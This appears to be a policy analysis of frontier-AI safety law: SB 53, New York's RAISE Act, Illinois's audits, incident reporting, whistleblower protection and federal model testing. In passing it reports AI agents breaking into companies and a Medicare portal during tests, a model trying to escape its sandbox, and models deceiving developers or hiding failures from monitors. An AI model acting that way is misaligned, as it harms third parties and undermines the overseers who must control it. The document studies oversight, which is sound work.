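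New York's law was stricter when the legislature passed it in 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version required developers to record safety tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests, and it let the attorney general see developers' safety protocols without redactions. It also required safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a safety standard set by the state.

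None of these provisions survived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law.

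The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office write regulations to carry out the act, a power California's officials lack. The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency, so it could ask for more than summaries without waiting for the legislature. It must agree to any alternative to the three-month schedule for summaries of internal-use risk, whereas in California the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule and inform the state. Whether New York uses these powers will depend on the office's staff, whom the large developers will pay for through a levy.

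Large developers in New York and Illinois will have to register their names, addresses, main owners and contacts for official inquiries. Each state can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. Each will also publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will help outsiders see which developers its law covers. At present, outsiders have to guess which companies SB 53 covers from their revenue and the size of their models.

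Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the third such state law and the first to require independent audits. They also warn that companies face a growing patchwork of state AI laws. So far, however, the three states are using the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer could probably satisfy all three laws with a single framework if it were detailed enough for New York.

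### Independent auditors

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the large developers it covers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors, which gives an auditor that hopes to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

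The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material departures and the reasons for them, and the strength of the developer's internal controls. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

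Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, so they have no guaranteed right to read the full text. The act does exempt unredacted copies from public records requests, which implies that officials may sometimes obtain them.

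The Daily Herald reports that, after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, lawmakers clarified what qualifications auditors need, what the audit covers and how proprietary information is protected. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

Illinois auditors will check compliance, which is narrower than judging whether a model is safe. They could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework even if the framework omitted an important one. An audit would still have been useful in the OpenAI disputes. An auditor with access to the company's files could quickly have established whether anyone had assigned Astra its risk tiers. The February dispute would have been harder to resolve, because an auditor has no more authority than anyone else to settle what an ambiguous sentence means. A yearly audit might also reach a model many months after its release,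 when two or three successors have already replaced it.

METR's voluntary review of Anthropic gives some idea of what the public may see in such a report. ETV Bharat reported its finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions made it hard for readers to check how METR had reached that conclusion. Illinois will require such reviews but will not remove this difficulty.

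California chose a voluntary approach to auditing. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. An analysis for the California Assembly describes them as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. They must have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess.

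AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. Companies looking for a credible auditor, and customers deciding whether to trust an audit, will be able to check the registry.

Assessments under SB 813 are voluntary, so a developer can volunteer if it is confident of a good result and decline if it has something to hide. The announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, lists requirements for the assessors but doesn't mention any requirement to publish their findings. The law may matter more later, by helping to prepare for mandatory audits. Illinois will need qualified auditors by 2028, few exist now, and California could make audits compulsory once there are enough of them.

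### Which models the threshold covers

Every duty described so far depends on whether a model counts as a frontier model, and many of the strongest models may not qualify. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan said most Claude models released in 2026 were below 10^26 operations, many of them far below.

California, New York and Illinois count computing in the same way, almost word for word. They include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model:

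*total = original training + all later modifications*

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the laws cover the model although neither stage passes the threshold alone. An upgraded model's total also includes the operations used to train the model it builds on. If a company took a model with a total of 9 × 10^25 and trained it further with 2 × 10^25, the laws would cover only the newer version.

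Whether the three laws cover the Claude models therefore depends on what Kaplan's figure includes. IT之家 reports it as training compute, without a breakdown. If it includes every stage of training, which is the natural reading, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside all three laws. If it covers only pretraining, or only the latest round of training on an older model, some could pass the 10^26 threshold once the rest is added. Models that used far less than 10^26 would probably stay below it either way, though some would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

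Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer. SB 53 covers any company that has trained a model above the threshold, and "most" implies that at least one Claude model exceeded it. But the framework has to cover only the company's frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, however capable, and a misleading statement about that model's dangers would not breach SB 53. In Illinois, the auditor would not have to examine the model.

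The public has not lost much so far, because Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. IT之家 cites recent ones for models ranging from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2. Those cards may be as informative as any that the law requires, but Anthropic could stop publishing them at any time for models below the threshold. California passed SB 53 partly because voluntary reporting had been inconsistent, and the law's threshold may have returned many new models to voluntary reporting.

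Including reinforcement learning in the count was sensible. Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on a general index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 because of training after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's later o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A law that counted only pretraining would miss much of what makes current models strong. Even a complete count is a poor guide when developers learn to get more capability from each operation, because a fixed threshold then covers fewer of the models that matter.

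Enforcement is harder still because none of the three laws requires a developer to publish how much computing it used. The company calculates the total itself, decides whether its model is covered, and need not tell anyone if it decides the model is not. The laws are also unclear about what counts toward the total. They do not mention the computing used for a large model whose answers the company then uses to train a smaller one.

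California has a procedure for revising the threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify who is covered. The department can only advise, so any change would need a new law.

### The free-speech objection

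The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws. A developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to publish opinions. The ingredients on a food label are facts, but whether a model might help to kill more than 50 people is a forecast on which experts disagree.

Courts most readily accept compelled speech when it is factual. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" to disclose that losing clients might still owe costs. States may generally require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information about their services in advertising, if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. For other compelled speech, courts often require the state to prove a compelling interest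 and use the least restrictive means, and few laws pass that test.

In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California found that two state reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because they pushed companies to take positions on controversial speech. The requirement in *NetChoice v. Bonta* made online businesses assess and report the danger that their services would expose children to harmful content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, large social media companies had to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California later settled with X and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting provisions.

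SB 53 is easier to defend in court than either law. The judges in *NetChoice* suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable, and SB 53 covers deaths, injuries and property damage. Its category of expert help with weapons comes closest to regulating content, but that category excludes information already publicly available in similar form. The company also writes the framework in its own words. Dates, intended uses and the names of outside evaluators are plainly factual. The summaries of risk assessments are the most open to challenge because they contain the developer's judgement on a disputed subject.

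A successful challenge would not necessarily invalidate all of SB 53. The act is severable, so if a court strikes out one provision, the others stay in force. A developer that won the right not to publish its risk summaries would still have to report critical safety incidents to the state.

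## Incident reports and whistleblowers

When something goes wrong, California officials depend on the incident reports that developers must file and on employees who decide to speak, as well as on the documents that developers publish. SB 53 provides for incident reports and employee disclosures, and for the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

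A developer has to report an event only if it is a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text, puts four kinds of event in this category:

| Event | Must someone die or suffer injury? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Yes | None |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, unless property damage exceeds $1 billion | The harm must come from one incident of the kinds in the act's definition of catastrophic risk |
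| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes | None |
| A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No | It must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in existence, the developer would not have to tell California unless the theft led to death or injury. By then, the thief might have been using the model for months. The act's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, so a theft of weights also counts if it results in property damage. The act gives no reason for the difference.

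Most break-ins by AI agents fall outside the definition too. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. If nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion, such a break-in is reportable only if the model deceived its developer, and a model that uses an open connection may not deceive anyone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack either, and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, calls that gap a mistake.

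Deception is the only category that can include a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The developer has to decide whether the model was deceptive, whether the behaviour happened outside a test meant to provoke it, and whether it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests is sensible, because developers would otherwise have a reason to run fewer of them. It probably excludes the attempts by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to escape its sandbox during an adversarial test.

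The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to apply. A model that hides a failed task from its monitor during ordinary work has deceived its developer, but the developer could reasonably conclude that the incident makes an event with more than 50 deaths no more likely. It could conclude the same about each of a thousand such incidents. The act has no rule for assessing them together, although a thousand deceptions would be much stronger evidence about the model than one.

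### When the clock starts

Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue, but only large ones can be fined for failing to. The act requires reports only about frontier models and merely encourages reports about others, so an incident involving one of the many Claude models that apparently fall below the compute threshold might not have to be reported.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police or a public safety agency, so the Office of Emergency Services may not be told first.

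The act does not define discovery. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the period as 15 days from the incident itself, which is stricter than the text that became law. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal illustrates how much the starting point matters. Had the 15-day rule applied, there would have been at least three possible deadlines:

- July 3, if a company discovers an incident as soon as its systems record it, which in this case was June 18;
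- August 27, if discovery happens when staff document the incident, as OpenAI's had by August 12;
- a later date, if discovery also requires someone to conclude that the incident meets the legal definition.

The second reading is closest to the ordinary meaning of the word, but it gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing old runs, and a company that never reviewed its old runs would not have discovered the break-in or had to report it. The choice of reading probably made no difference in this case, because the break-in caused no known injury.

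### What the state receives, and who may read it

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Office of Emergency Services' web page on the act, links to a secure portal for these reports. Members of the public can use it too. The form has to ask for only four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
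- whether it involved internal use of a model.

The developer does not have to attach logs, explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent another incident. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to. The office must review every report from a developer, and may review those from the public.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The act does not provide for warning the victim of an attack, or other developers whose models might behave the same way. The Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason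 to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, but the exemption has no end date, so it also covers flaws repaired years ago.

Starting on January 1, 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult because the state has perhaps five to eight large developers. If the office reviewed only one incident in a year, almost any detail could identify the company, so the office may release little more than a count. A count of zero could mean that the models behaved well, that they misbehaved without hurting anyone, or that a developer failed to notice or report something.

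California could eventually receive fewer reports than the act suggests, because the office can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead. The federal rule must be at least substantially equivalent, but it need not require developers to send anything to the state. New York's act avoids this problem by requiring developers that use a federal alternative to send the state copies at the same time.

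### Confidential summaries of internal use

The state learns about unreleased models mainly from the summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. An official might learn from one that a company had tested whether an internal model could get around its monitors, and what the company concluded.

The act requires a developer to summarize "any" assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, but leaves the number of assessments and the choice of models to the company's own safety framework. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk should also apply to these summaries, but a company that tested little and accurately said so would not breach it.

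Summaries can also come late. Anthropic had three internal models dated between August and November 2026, and officials could first learn of more than one of them from a summary at the end of the year, after staff had used the models for weeks or months. The summary need not include models below the compute threshold.

The act also doesn't make clear what the office should do with a worrying summary. It requires the office to review incident reports but not summaries, and the yearly report covers only incidents. The office must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The act expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other parts of government, but it doesn't mention summaries. An official in Sacramento who read something alarming in one would therefore have no express authority to send it to CAISI, which has the expertise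 to test the model. New York's act lets its office share summaries with other government bodies.

A summary is still better than nothing because it creates a dated record of what the company believed. After an accident, an attorney general could compare that record with the company's internal files.

### Deadlines in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois use the same four categories as California. The state laws differ mainly in how soon a report is due and which event starts the deadline. The European Union's AI Act instead requires reports of "serious incidents" involving models that pose systemic risk. By default, these include every model above the act's compute threshold.

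| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice |
| Start of the clock | Discovery, which the act does not define | The developer's determination that an incident has occurred, or its learning of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | The developer's learning of facts that support a reasonable belief in an incident | Under the code, the developer's awareness of its model's involvement |
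| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

The "reasonable belief" test improves on California's because the deadline is counted from when staff learn the relevant facts, so a company cannot postpone it by delaying a formal conclusion. If New York or Illinois law had covered the Medicare case, a report would have been due by August 15 at the latest, instead of August 27. But the test does not help when the facts are in a log that no one has read.

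The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It sets no later date for the duty to report incidents, so developers there must report incidents a year before they must publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois will produce yearly summaries, but later than California. New York will start in 2028, and Illinois by January 1, 2029. Their summaries may include recommendations for changing the law, which California's need not.

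Europe counts more kinds of harm. An incident is serious under the AI Act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, adds reporting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so EU regulators would learn of it within five days, while California regulators might never learn of it. Signatories must also send updates while they deal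 with the incident and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. However, the European rules mostly cover harm that has already happened.

### Near misses in aviation and medicine

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

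The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential accounts of dangerous situations to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details and circulates the lessons. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration does not use the reports for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. Airlines must also notify federal investigators immediately of accidents and listed events, such as a fire in flight or a flight control failure, even when nobody is hurt.

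Medical device makers must report near misses under a more general test. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, about any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again. The 30 days normally start when any employee learns of the event. If a manufacturer decides that an event is not reportable, it must keep a record of its reasoning, which FDA inspectors can read.

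A recurrence test would suit AI well. After an agent broke into a health agency's server, its developer would have to ask what a similar agent might do next time in a hospital's network, even though nobody was hurt the first time. The developer's view would not be final, whereas under SB 53 it largely is, because California's developers apply the act's definition themselves and don't have to record why they decided against reporting an event. An attorney general could sue over a missing report, but would first have to learn that a reportable event had occurred.

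Aviation's promise of leniency is harder to copy. Pilots who report a mistake risk their licence and career, so protecting them from punishment brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden. A large AI developer with the same protection might report a reckless test just to avoid a penalty. A compromise would be to protect prompt reports of near misses but not of events that caused harm. The number of reports is another difficulty, since tens of thousands of incidents were already under investigation in September 2026. Aviation handles a comparable number by screening the reports and studying the most important ones closely.

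Some proposals move in this direction. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The word "could" means the requirement would cover near misses, but the wording Engadget quotes would make developers only look for such conduct, not report what they found. Lau and colleagues note that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in Congress in July that would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents. Voluntary reporting works in aviation, where compulsory rules also apply and many thousands of people can file reports. There are only a handful of developers, so a voluntary system for AI could miss an incident because a single company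 chose not to report it.

### Whom the law protects for speaking up

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has decided not to report something. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for a protected disclosure or use a contract or policy to prevent one.

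To be protected, the employee must make the disclosure to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists, so the more than two dozen people who described the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI to Axios could not have relied on it, whatever their jobs.

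Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously through an internal channel. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and share the concerns and its responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. A safety researcher dismissed after going to the attorney general must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend it. When deciding whether to issue the order, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The court can also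 award legal fees.

Employees outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves this law. Since a large developer violates SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework, any employee can report such a breach with some protection. But the general law does not protect reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation. If a product engineer found that an internal model could copy itself out of the company's network, the general law would protect the engineer's report if the company had left out a safeguard that its framework required. If the framework required no such safeguard, only a colleague with safety duties could report the danger under SB 53's protection. A vague framework therefore limits what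 most staff can safely reveal, as well as what the state can enforce.

Other states' laws are broader on this point. The Illinois General Assembly copied California's idea of a covered employee, but the state's general Whistleblower Act also protects any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In New York, the final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, the state's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report such dangers. EU law also protects contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

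### The dispute over the late amendments

*San Francisco Public Press* criticized the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 soon after the law passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), attributes the weakening of the law more generally to lobbying by the technology industry. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on safety as employees, but SB 53 does not mention them.

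The criticism of the eligibility rules is sound. Frontier developers use outside testers and contractors for some of their most sensitive safety work, and those people may see a failure before any covered employee does. A researcher who is unsure whether their job counts as safety work may also stay silent, because a court would decide that only after the company had retaliated. But "illusion" is too strong a word, because the law puts a heavy burden of proof on the employer and the general whistleblower law partly protects other employees.

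Not all the late changes favoured the companies. An earlier California Assembly analysis describes a bill aimed at risks of more than 100 deaths, but the final law lowered the figure to 50.

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. *Artificial intelligence models*, the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill, describes its whistleblower protections as "enhanced". Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025, and his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents it as putting into law the "trust, but verify" approach of the governor's working group. In its findings, the Legislature says that prompt incident reports would let the government respond when a model develops threatening capabilities, and that whistleblowers are a key means of making the industry more transparent.

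This case for the law is strongest in comparison with the past, when a frontier developer had no specific duty to tell California about a dangerous incident. It is weaker on early warning, because three of the four categories require serious harm to have happened already. The state will therefore usually learn about a threatening capability only after it has hurt someone.

### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the main proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. The bill's text lists six sponsors, three from each party.

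A bill before Congress would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report certain problems at AI companies, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). These include security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. A contractor who reported that a developer had left its model's weights exposed would be protected even if no one had stolen them. Under SB 53, the same contractor would not count as a covered employee.

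Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act argue that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from coming forward. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that twenty-two groups wrote in favour of the bill to the chairman of the Senate health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over it. In late September 2026 Senator Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November.

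The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, also included whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The two later split the draft into 11 bills. A separate safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report safety incidents and undergo outside review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bills could be combined for a House vote in December. If Congress replaces the state laws, the federal definition of an incident will matter more than the reporting deadline, because a 72-hour rule would apply only to events that meet the definition.

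## Voluntary testing by federal agencies

Federal agencies already test frontier models with the developers' consent, while Congress considers requiring developers to report incidents. The agencies' testers can run a model before its release, whereas California's officials only read the developer's account of it. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with five developers. An executive order of June 2026 added a second, partly classified process led by the National Security Agency (NSA). No law requires companies to take part in either process.

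### What CAISI tests

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI the following year. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five companies. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the centre's official initials are now CAISSI, according to the Department of Commerce.

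Under the agreements, CAISI examines models both before and after release. NIST, the centre's parent institute, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a chatbot refuses to write malware, a tester learns little about whether it could. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure what someone might get from the model by stealing or tricking it. The centre concentrates on what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

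Few people at the Commerce Department could judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. CAISI therefore convenes experts from across the government in the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security (*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*). When the Commerce Department created the group in November 2024, its members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA, and from Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy and its national laboratories. Officials from these agencies may join the evaluations and regularly comment on them. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where specialists can compare a model's answers with secret information.

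By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. No later official total seems to be public. The figure is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how many models it covers, how long the testers had with each, or whether any developer changed a model because of the results. The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or what it would do if a model did badly.

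The centre is small for this work. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that it lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

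CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has run the centre since then. Congress has never given CAISI a permanent legal basis, so an administration could redirect or close it without a new law.

### What CAISI publishes

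CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what the centre can tell the public. A company deciding whether to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, could learn a good deal from the 21-page report. CAISI found that the model was probably the most capable of its kind, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026). It seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to hijack it or get around its safeguards. But NIST (2026) warns that people who run such a model on their own computers can circumvent its safeguards anyway.

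The public gets nothing comparable on the unreleased American models that CAISI tests under its agreements. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the new executive order. Later that month Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers.

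Despite the pause, the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared in July, as did a joint assessment with Britain of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had directed it to study both in its own AI plan. He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with developers. The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November and that the White House had not answered the news agency's specific questions about it.

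The administration is also moving CAISI closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both may be right, but while the findings remain unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened them.

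### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The White House had been considering reviews of new models since at least the spring. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an early draft of the executive order would have made these reviews mandatory, and that a later draft would have given the government access to each model for 90 days. The order Trump signed on June 2 makes the reviews voluntary and allows up to 30 days of access.

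Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
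2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

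The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. Suppose a developer finished training a model in March, used it internally all summer and planned to give it to partners on September 1. The government's access would begin on August 2 at the earliest, after months of internal use.

The order's benchmark improves on the compute threshold in California's SB 53 in one respect: it measures ability directly, so it could include a capable model that falls below that threshold. But California's threshold is public, whereas the government shares the federal one only with developers and researchers it considers appropriate. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreement.

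The order adds that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore cannot use that section to block a release, even if the model does badly in the tests. The clause does not prevent Congress from requiring tests, as several bills would.

### After the August deadline

On August 3 a White House official said the administration had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with companies the next day but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The official said the White House does not have to share something widely just because it is not secret. The text was still unpublished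 on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The government would keep the models it reviews in high-security environments, limit employees' access to them and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

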